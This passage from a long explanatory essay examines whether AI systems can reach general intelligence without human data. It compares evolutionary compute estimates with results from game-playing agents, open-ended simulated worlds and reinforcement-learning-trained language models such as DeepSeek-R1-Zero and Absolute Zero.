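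Dividing 10^41 FLOP by the genome's full capacity gives about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit, about 30,000 times the largest published estimate of the computation used in an AI training run. This ratio is consistent with both an optimist's view that evolution was extraordinarily wasteful and a sceptic's view that good genomes are extraordinarily hard to find, so we have to look at how the computation was used.

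### What engineers could skip

Much of evolution's work clearly did little to produce intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, not on how many an efficient search would need. Selection was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal could die of an infection while a less clever one survived because it digested grass better. Engineers could use far fewer agents and test directly for the abilities they want.

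Learning systems can also use gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each connection in a network would affect its error, so one example can guide millions of changes at once. Natural selection works only through which animals leave descendants. The advantage of gradients is very large when a network predicts text or images, because training compares each prediction with the right answer. It is smaller when a system learns only from an occasional reward, so learning from scratch can still take a lot of computation even with gradients.

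The alignment researcher Quintin Pope describes another kind of waste in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay against the idea that AI must repeat the sudden rise in human abilities. In most species, each brain might make billions of small changes to itself over a lifetime, but nearly all of them are lost when the animal dies, and selection only slightly adjusts the genes of the next generation. AI training keeps its changes and builds on them. Pope adds that researchers have tried putting much more computation into the inner loop than the outer one, with little benefit. In one meta-learning method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of it.

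Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks engineers can skip evolution's outer loop almost entirely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that people write for a learning system, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and evolution to the engineers themselves. He doesn't rule out automated searches that adjust a few settings, but he expects people to design the main algorithm and understand how it works.

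Byrnes bases this partly on history. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding millions of simulated birds. He also thinks automated design is worthwhile when the thing being designed is quick to run and too complicated for people to write. An image-recognition program meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and must capture a huge number of details about how trucks and trees look. A learning algorithm meets neither, because it may need weeks on a supercomputer to show whether it works and, in his view, depends on fairly simple principles, such as that objects are made of other objects and that things seen once will probably appear again. When he wrote, people had designed every learning algorithm he considered important. DiscoRL has since shown that a search can find a competitive learning rule, but that is no reason to think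 a search is necessary.

Byrnes's claim that the algorithm is simple is the weak point in his argument. If a brain's learning depends on hundreds of special-purpose rules for noticing faces, following a gaze or avoiding cliffs, people might take a very long time to write an equivalent. Byrnes expects engineers to leave out most of these rules and supply their own rewards, which would work only if the rules they leave out aren't needed for intelligence.

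Brenden Lake and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this in *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017). They argued that people learn quickly because even as infants they have some grasp of how objects move and what other people want, and because they build causal explanations. A general learning algorithm without such knowledge would lack much of what makes human learning efficient. In their view, the hard part is supplying the missing priors (assumptions that a learner has before it sees the evidence). They did not insist that all of this knowledge is innate, and a machine might learn it. The experiments with simulated chicks suggest that a machine can learn some of it from fairly little experience, at least in vision. There is no comparable evidence that a network given only a chick's or a baby's experience would come to understand other people's intentions.

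### What people inherit from each other

Besides genes, a modern person inherits language, numbers, tools and a large stock of knowledge from earlier people. A system that learns without human data gets none of this cultural inheritance. Even if it started with a perfect copy of a newborn's brain, it would have no parents, teachers or books to learn from.

Pope estimates that culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. The comparison is very rough because it treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, and in MacKay's model a sexual species could gain thousands of bits in a generation. But culture clearly changes much faster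 than genes, since people have gone from stone tools to computers with nearly the same brains.

We can put a rough ceiling on the computation behind human culture. Demographers estimate that about 10^11 people have ever been born. Using the 10^24 FLOP of the lifetime anchor for each person gives

10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP

This estimate is generous, because many of those people died as children and most of what the others thought was never passed on. It is a millionth of the evolution anchor, so adding culture hardly changes the computation needed to rerun all of evolution. But for someone who hopes to skip evolution by writing the learning algorithm, it could be the largest remaining computation. It is about 200 million times the largest published training estimate, and at the H100's efficiency it would use as much energy as the world does in about 170 years.

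The figure is an upper limit only for learners that are as efficient as people and start with something equivalent to a newborn human's brain. It also leaves out what it would take to provide the world they learn in. People discovered how metals melt by heating real ore, but learners in a simulation can discover this only if its designers already know it and build it in.

A generally intelligent system might not need to rediscover much of culture. A baby from 20,000 years ago would probably learn to read and drive if it grew up today, so its general ability to learn didn't depend on anyone having invented writing or cars. To test whether a system can learn, researchers could train it without human data and then teach it from books. It would have to discover human knowledge for itself only if they wanted it to be useful without being taught any. Language is a harder case, because we don't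 know how much of human reasoning depends on growing up with language.

### Whether a hand-written algorithm is still "from scratch"

If people write the learning algorithm, they supply something that evolution had to find. The system can still count as learning from scratch by the usual definition, as AlphaZero and MuZero do. That definition allows a general rule for adjusting connections, but a module that already recognises faces or predicts how objects fall is built-in structure. Many designs lie between the two. For example, an image network that treats neighbouring pixels as related has some built-in information about space, but none about any particular object.

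Hand-written algorithms seriously weaken the sceptical version of the timescale argument, which assumes that a learner would have to repeat most of evolution's work. They also weaken the hopeful version, because the more of that work engineers take over, the less evidence evolution's success provides that they will succeed. Evolution showed that a process with no designer can produce a brain that learns as well as ours, but not that an algorithm written by people, combined with reward and a few years of computation, can do the same.

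## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Games provide most of the evidence on whether a learning algorithm written by people can work without human examples. They are easy to simulate and have built-in scoring, and in a few of them researchers have trained similar systems with and without human data. Human data was unnecessary in Go and nearly indispensable in StarCraft II, while in Montezuma's Revenge researchers found a substitute for it.

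### Go with and without human games

The first versions of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that starts with random moves and learns only by playing itself.

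In each position, a neural network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations along lines of play that seem promising or that it has explored little. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network then adjusts its probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. A win-or-loss reward carries little information, but the search makes up for much of this by giving the network a better move to copy in every position. The search works only because it has the exact rules and can try a move without playing it.

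AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

The absence of human games explains only part of that margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a comparison of four network designs trained on the same set of games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. The strongest AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points, so network design could account for much of that lead.

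A fairer comparison used the same network design for both methods. The researchers trained a second network to predict expert moves from a large archive of human games, and it chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time. It played better than the self-taught program at first but lost its lead within 24 hours, though it remained better at predicting human moves. Because this second network had no RL training after learning to imitate people, the experiment compared imitation with RL. It did not test Kurenkov's proposal, which was to start from human games and then improve by RL.

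AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing Kurenkov's proposal. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and also received some handcrafted information about each position. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so Kurenkov was right that a program could start from human games and become superhuman. Master later lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, but this doesn't establish that the human games held it back, because the two programs also differed in their handcrafted inputs.

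AlphaGo Zero still received some knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring, the grid structure of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it didn't use the symmetries of the Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in a match while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Training took far more computing power than playing, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating practice games.

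MuZero also removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it remained superhuman in all three board games and outperformed earlier systems on the Atari video games. Learning the rules need not be a serious obstacle, then, at least in a game. But MuZero still practised in a perfect simulator, which supplied the result of every real move and the winner of each game.

### StarCraft II and the value of human replays

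StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go, and sees enemy units only when their own are nearby. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league, above 99.8% of ranked human players, but its training began with human replays.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why random exploration works badly in the game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, because it has to construct the right buildings and learn to use the new units before they help. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed for aircraft to become an advantage.

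AlphaStar used human data in three ways. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 replays. During RL, it paid a penalty whenever its choices moved away from those of the imitating agent. It also sometimes earned rewards for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units. The researchers measured the effect of each in a simplified version of the experiment:

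| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing has a rating of 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent has a rating of 418. The agent without human data was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. By the standard Elo formula, it would win about one game in 3,000 against the agent that used human data in all three ways.

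RL after imitation added only 84 points without the penalty, and introducing the penalty added another 380. Human data apparently gave the agent a competent start and also stopped it from abandoning useful strategies while it learned.

The experiment is strong evidence that human data saves a great deal of practice, but weaker evidence that StarCraft II can't be learned without human data. The simplified version used one map and one of the game's three races, and limited RL to 10^10 steps. In full training, each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, or nearly 2 × 10^11 steps, so the agent without human data had about a twentieth as much practice. DeepMind (2019) says that all the agents that began the full training had already learned from human games, so there was no full-length run without human data.

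### Dota 2 and a handmade reward

OpenAI ran a self-play experiment at full length in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Its system, OpenAI Five, learned without human replays and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, although opponents abandoned over 40% of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

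OpenAI estimated that the system had practised for about 45,000 years of game time. Figures in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) suggest about 66,000 years, since training processed about a million steps per second for 180 days and each step covered 0.133 seconds of play. The system also trained on over a thousand times as many steps as the AlphaStar agent that learned without human data.

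Training OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fifteenth of what Cotra's lifetime anchor assigns to one human brain over 32 years, yet the system had about 1,400 times as much experience. Its network was tiny compared with a brain, so each second of play took very little computation. Estimating feasibility from computation alone can therefore miss a large need for experience, which would matter in any task where practice is hard to obtain.

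People also supplied a lot of knowledge about the game. The system's reward included points for events such as collecting resources or a character dying. Berner and colleagues based this reward on their team's familiarity with Dota 2, and say these extra signals were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts set the order for buying items and controlled the courier that delivers them. The system played only 17 of the game's 117 characters and received about 16,000 numbers describing the situation instead of an image of the screen.

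A difference in rewards helps explain why the results in StarCraft II and Dota 2 seem to conflict. AlphaStar's agent without human data had to learn from wins and losses. OpenAI Five's reward included human judgments about what counts as progress in the game, so it learned only partly from scratch.

Developing a system can also take much more computation than its final training run. OpenAI changed the game settings and the network over twenty times during the ten months, adapting the existing system each time instead of starting again. Afterwards, the researchers trained a new system from scratch with the final design. It took a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the original. They point out that they could not have done this at the outset, because the final design came from what they learned during the original run.

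### Montezuma's Revenge with and without a demonstration

Montezuma's Revenge allows a closer comparison, because researchers solved the same exploration problem both with and without a human demonstration. In this Atari game, the player explores rooms, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. DeepMind's first successful Atari agent scored zero on it. Agents that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations did better. Salimans and Chen list two that scored about 3,700 and 6,600 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.

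Salimans and Chen's method starts an agent near the end of a recorded game and gradually moves the starting point back. It needed one demonstration. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The demonstration removed most of the need for exploration, but the agent still needed about 50 billion frames of training, or about 26 years of play at 60 frames per second. This took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The agent scored 74,500 points, picking up extra diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about.

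The agent was also fragile. Its average score fell to about 10,000 in a common test of robustness, in which the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the player chooses. The method also worked much less well in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

Go-Explore found its own demonstrations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, thought earlier methods failed because agents forgot how to reach promising places, or kept trying random moves on the way back and never arrived. Go-Explore avoids both problems in the following way:

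1. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouping those that look alike in a small, simplified version of the screen.
2. It picks one from the archive, preferring those it has explored less, and restores the game to exactly that point.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.
4. Once it has found high-scoring sequences, it trains an agent on them with a version of Salimans and Chen's method, which makes the agent robust to disturbances.

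*Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, divided it into an exploration phase and a later training phase for robustness. In the 2020 experiments, each exploration run took 2 billion frames. The researchers then trained the final agent on the best sequences from ten such runs for another 10 billion frames, bringing the total to 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of play.

| Method | Help beyond the game and its score | Average score when the game sometimes repeats actions |
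|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | A human demonstration, restoring saved states | 10,000 |
| Go-Explore | Restoring saved states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Restoring saved states, plus the player's position, room, level and keys | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore without restoring | The player's position, room, level and keys | 97,728 |

A human demonstration therefore wasn't necessary, and without one Go-Explore did better under the harder test. With knowledge of the game, it passed the human record of 1.2 million points. This knowledge was very simple. Small handwritten programs read the player's location and possessions from the screen, and Go-Explore used this information to decide which situations to treat as different.

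Restoring a saved state is a much bigger advantage, and one that evolution never had. It allows thousands of attempts from the same hard-to-reach position, whereas an animal that dies after reaching a new valley can't return there to try again. Ecoffet and colleagues showed that the method can work without restoring states, by training an agent to get back to the chosen situation through its own actions, but that version had the game knowledge. All of these results on Montezuma's Revenge relied on at least one of the two kinds of help.

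The researchers also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. A standard RL method earned no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found solutions within 20 million. 99% of Go-Explore's 200 complete runs produced a reliable agent. Go-Explore again restored saved states, and it took the positions of the gripper, doors and latches directly from the simulator.

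### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is closer to an open-ended world. Its landscape is different in each new game, and a player who wants a diamond must first gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and make a better pickaxe. For several years, researchers held competitions to build programs that could get a diamond, and gave competitors recordings of human experts playing.

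Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. Their method, DreamerV3, learns a world model that predicts rewards and the results of actions. The agent then practises on sequences of up to 16 steps that the model generates, while another network estimates the reward after that. The same settings worked on over 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, so people didn't have to redesign the algorithm for Minecraft. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

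However, the researchers changed the game so that blocks broke much faster than usual. Normally, a player has to hold down a button for many steps to break a block, which an agent trying random actions rarely does. They also let the agent make a tool with a single action instead of using a mouse to arrange materials in a menu. The agent received a reward the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. These rewards were still sparse, but they guided the agent toward the diamond.

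Each agent played for 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's normal 20 steps per second. Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 found diamonds "reliably", while *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which modifies the same method, says DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Hafner and colleagues counted how many of the trained agents ever found a diamond. An agent can find one during training and still fail in most episodes.

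OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), published in 2022, first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video, and then improved through RL. It used normal mouse and keyboard controls, without the faster block-breaking that DreamerV3 had. After RL it collected diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute episodes. When the researchers applied the same RL to a network that started with random settings, it earned almost no reward. Because VPT and DreamerV3 faced different versions of the task, DreamerV3's result is not evidence that learning from scratch beats learning from video in Minecraft. VPT's own comparison suggests that, with normal controls and that learning method, human data made the difference between success and almost complete failure.

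A later system in the Dreamer series returned to human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 learned a world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised only inside that model, without using the real game. With a mouse and keyboard, and prompts that guided it through intermediate tasks, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and reached diamonds in 0.7%. Practising inside a learned model could matter a great deal for tasks that are slow or dangerous to practise in reality, but it makes human recordings more important, because the model learns from them how the world works.

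### Training over many worlds

All these agents practised for a task that people had chosen. Evolution also changed the tasks, as animals moved into new surroundings and became each other's predators and prey. In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which imitates some of this on a small scale. POET pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It makes new courses by slightly altering existing ones, such as by widening gaps or raising stumps, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for its walkers. Each walker practises on its own course, and POET regularly tests whether a walker from another course would do better on it.

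These exchanges were important. A walker on flat ground might settle into shuffling along on one knee. If a copy moved to a course with stumps, it had to learn to stand up, and could then return to the flat ground and walk faster than before. POET solved some courses that the same learning method failed to solve, whether it started on them directly or trained on a simple series of steadily harder versions. This supports the idea that practice on tasks that don't seem to lead to a difficult skill may help a system learn it. Clune, who also worked on Go-Explore, has argued for more research on systems that generate their own tasks.

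But POET was much less open-ended than nature. People designed the walker's body, the kinds of obstacles, the reward for moving forward and the rule for deciding which courses to keep. POET could widen a gap, but it couldn't create a world in which walking was useless. Its walkers also mostly specialized in particular courses and did not become good at learning in general.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained agents on a wide range of tasks in XLand, a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds with different landscapes, objects, goals and other players. A goal might be to put one object near another or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives a description of its goal as an input, one of the remedies Kurenkov had suggested. The final generation of agents trained for about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.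 DeepMind then tested them on tasks they hadn't seen, including hand-designed versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents made at least some progress on nearly all of them without further training, often by experimenting until they detected that they had reached the goal.

The XLand agents transfer what they learn much more broadly than AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go. But the unfamiliar tasks had the same physics as the training tasks, and their goals were built from the same components. Success at hide-and-seek in XLand is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn Minecraft, and even weaker evidence that it could learn to read.

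In 2023, DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* described a successor called the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. AdA trained on an enlarged version of XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. It had several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next, so it benefited from using the early attempts to discover the rules. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that AdA could nearly do. After training, AdA could work out unfamiliar tasks within a few minutes, at about the speed of human players, without changing its network's weights.

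AdA clearly separates the two loops of learning. Its training was a slow outer loop that took billions of steps and produced an inner loop that learns in minutes. This partly answers Cotra's objection to the genome anchor, that nobody had yet built such a fast learner. AdA learned new tasks at human speed, but they all came from a single family, while Cotra had in mind a wide range of video games.

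### Searching for the learning rule

In POET, XLand and AdA, people wrote the rule that adjusted the networks during training, but in DiscoRL, which *Nature* published in 2025, an automated search found the rule. The researchers ran one search on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule did better on those games than the leading rules written by people. It also worked well on ProcGen, a set of video games not used in that search. When they added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the search, for a total of 103 environments, the new rule did better still on other tasks that were not part of the search.

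The rule transfers broadly, but what an agent has learned with it does not. An agent that uses the rule in a new game still starts with no knowledge of that game and may need many millions of steps to become good at it. AdA can master an unfamiliar task in minutes, but only within XLand. Neither system combines fast learning with a wide range of tasks, as general intelligence requires.

People also influenced DiscoRL's search more than the term "machine-discovered" implies. They decided what information the rule could use and what kind of predictions an agent could make. Most of the environments they chose had already proved useful for testing RL. Atari games award frequent points for sensible play because their designers wanted beginners to enjoy them. Using such games in the search may favour rules that suit tasks with clear signs of progress.

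DiscoRL weakens the sceptical argument in one respect, because its search found a competitive learning rule with far less computation than evolution required. But the search used gradients and networks that people had developed over decades, and it started from a point that evolution took a very long time to reach. It doesn't show how much computation the whole process would take without that help.

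### Where learning from scratch has worked

The clearest successes share three conditions. A computer can provide plenty of practice by running many copies of the task at once, scoring is exact, and the agent can fail as often as necessary without doing any harm. Go meets all three, and self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. StarCraft II meets them too, but learning without human data failed there within the practice allowed. The conditions are therefore not sufficient, and the agent also needs some way to find its first useful strategies. A handmade reward helped with this in Dota 2, and an archive of saved game states helped in Montezuma's Revenge.

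RL's successes are concentrated in games partly because of how researchers choose their experiments. Games are convenient and make success easy to demonstrate, so we would see many successes there even if RL worked equally well elsewhere. Comparisons within a single game are therefore more informative. AlphaStar's agents and VPT's two starting points show that human data makes a large difference when most other things stay the same.

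Recent results cast more doubt on the need for a simulator that is easy to run than on the other two conditions. In 2022, Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues reported in *DayDreamer* that a four-legged robot had learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. It used an earlier version of the Dreamer method, so most of its practice took place in its own world model. Walking is a modest skill, and people had designed a reward that guided the robot through each stage, but the experiment shows that learning from scratch doesn't always require years of experience. Dreamer 4 went further by practising entirely in a learned model, though it needed human recordings to build it.

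Exact scoring has proved harder to do without. Every system here received its reward from a program that could check the result, such as a won game, an item in Minecraft or an object on a shelf. AdA and DiscoRL needed less human design in other respects, but they relied on large collections of tasks that a computer could score. No such program exists for many abilities we associate with general intelligence, such as giving good advice or choosing a worthwhile research question. Under Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, one simple reward could produce these abilities indirectly in an environment rich enough to require them, but none of these experiments used an environment nearly that rich.

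Evolution had the equivalent of all three conditions. An enormous number of animals provided the practice, survival and reproduction served as the score, and the process could continue despite any number of deaths as long as some animals survived. The natural world was also far richer than Minecraft or XLand. Engineers can already provide the practice and the scoring for narrow tasks, but they don't yet have a comparably rich world in which large amounts of practice are feasible.

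## Experiments in language and reasoning

The most general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which can write software, explain a contract and solve competition mathematics. Much of their recent progress came from RL, but that RL begins only after pretraining on human text. They therefore do not learn from scratch, and belong on the first rung of the ladder, beside AlphaGo. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also compare them with AlphaGo, and argue that general intelligence will need a different start.

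The word "zero" in the names of some of these systems adds to the confusion. In AlphaGo Zero, it meant that the network began with random settings and saw no human games. In language models, its meaning is much weaker and varies from one system to another.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

Developers often add a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model imitates worked solutions written by people or stronger models. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the "Zero" in the name refers only to that omission.

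During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for following a required format. The learning rule then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over time it wrote longer answers, checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Early accounts give 71.0% instead of 77.9%.

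RL started from a network with 671 billion parameters that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. These contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this exposure to written reasoning enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to choose from.

An accuracy of 15.6% before any RL is a very good start. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, so the model would almost always have something to reinforce. By contrast, an agent guessing at the 20-step combination lock would need a trillion episodes to succeed once. The whole RL run used about 5.3 million attempts. Their right-or-wrong rewards carried at most about 5.3 million bits, because of the one-bit limit, which is far less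 than a model can learn from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek's experiment shows that a pretrained model hardly needs demonstrations of reasoning to become good at mathematics. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from human-style examples and had further stages of training, yet it scored only 79.8% on the same examination. The extra stages helped much more on AlpacaEval, a test of how well answers suit users, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Exact scoring was as important here as in games. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek couldn't construct a dependable automatic reward, so it relied on human annotation and used RL for only a few hundred steps.

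*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) applied a similar method to a trillion-parameter model. After a first stage of RL, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. The researchers then collected its shortest correct solutions, trained the original network to imitate them, and ran RL again, which raised the score to 92.5%. A model about a tenth the size, trained the same way, reached only 65.3% in the first stage.

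Tang and his co-authors repeatedly describe this as learning to reason "from scratch", but both models had already been pretrained. The influence of pretraining sometimes shows in the larger model's reasoning, which includes phrases like "brain fart" and "wing it" that Tang and colleagues trace to internet forums. They also state that pretrained knowledge forms a "rigid upper bound" and that RL can't invent a proof technique that was missing from the pretraining text. They didn't test this by removing a technique from the text and checking whether RL recovered it, so it remains a conjecture.

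### Absolute Zero

DeepSeek still had to supply questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. Its model generates its own programming problems, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In each problem, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

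The same model proposes the problems and solves them. As a solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with penalties for bad formatting. As a proposer, it earns nothing for a problem that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate

so a problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875. The rule keeps problems hard but possible, and the model builds its own curriculum without anyone having to sort tasks by difficulty.

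The main experiments began with versions of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. A 7-billion-parameter version specialised for code raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its score in mathematics alone rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it was never trained on mathematics directly. These are large gains for a system that was given no training problems except one trivial program that returns its input.

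How much a model gained depended on its pretraining. The 14-billion-parameter version started at 40.1%, almost the same as the 7-billion version, but gained 13.2 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the smaller model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters started at 16.0% and gained only 3.2 points. The method also needs a model that can already write valid programs. A network with random weights would produce almost nothing but gibberish, which the interpreter could not turn into problems.

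| System | Starting point | What "zero" leaves out | What people still supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random network | Human games | The rules of Go | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Network pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens | Worked solutions to imitate | Questions with checkable answers | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | Pretrained network with a trillion parameters | Worked solutions by people | Questions with reference answers | AIME 2026: 84.2%, then 92.5% |
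| Absolute Zero, 7-billion code model | Pretrained network | Worked solutions, questions and answers | Three types of problem and a Python interpreter | Overall average: 40.2% to 50.4% |

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Even if none of these systems started from scratch, RL might have taught them to reason in ways that human text had not. That would be some evidence for the power of learning from reward. Researchers disagree about how often it happens, and much of the disagreement involves a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

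pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL makes a model much better at one of them while it loses a rare ability to solve the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does almost three times as well as the original. With 256 attempts, the original nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

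Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The models trained with RL did better when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

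Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in one test. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Programming answers also had to pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by luck. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

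The learning rule helps explain why new abilities are rare, because the model has nothing to reinforce on questions that it always gets wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model would have to learn from these questions to go beyond its present ability. In their tests on five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added solutions from a teacher for 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, repeated this over three rounds, and chose the RL problems by difficulty. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. The teacher's solutions apparently helped the models solve problems that they couldn't learn to solve from reward alone, although the choice of problems may have contributed too.

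The best evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters produced no complete solution in 128 attempts per problem, and ordinary RL made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Progress from this soon stalled, but by then the model occasionally wrote a complete solution. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

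This is hard to describe as choosing among solutions the model already had. If the first test covered all 100 problems set aside for testing, it included 12,800 failures in a row, which suggests an original success rate below about one in 4,000. After RL, the model almost always succeeded. However, it could already read instructions and write code, and people had provided the partial credit that got its learning started. Sun and colleagues also tested trained models on another set of programming tasks. The models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

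Other experiments give mixed results on combining skills:

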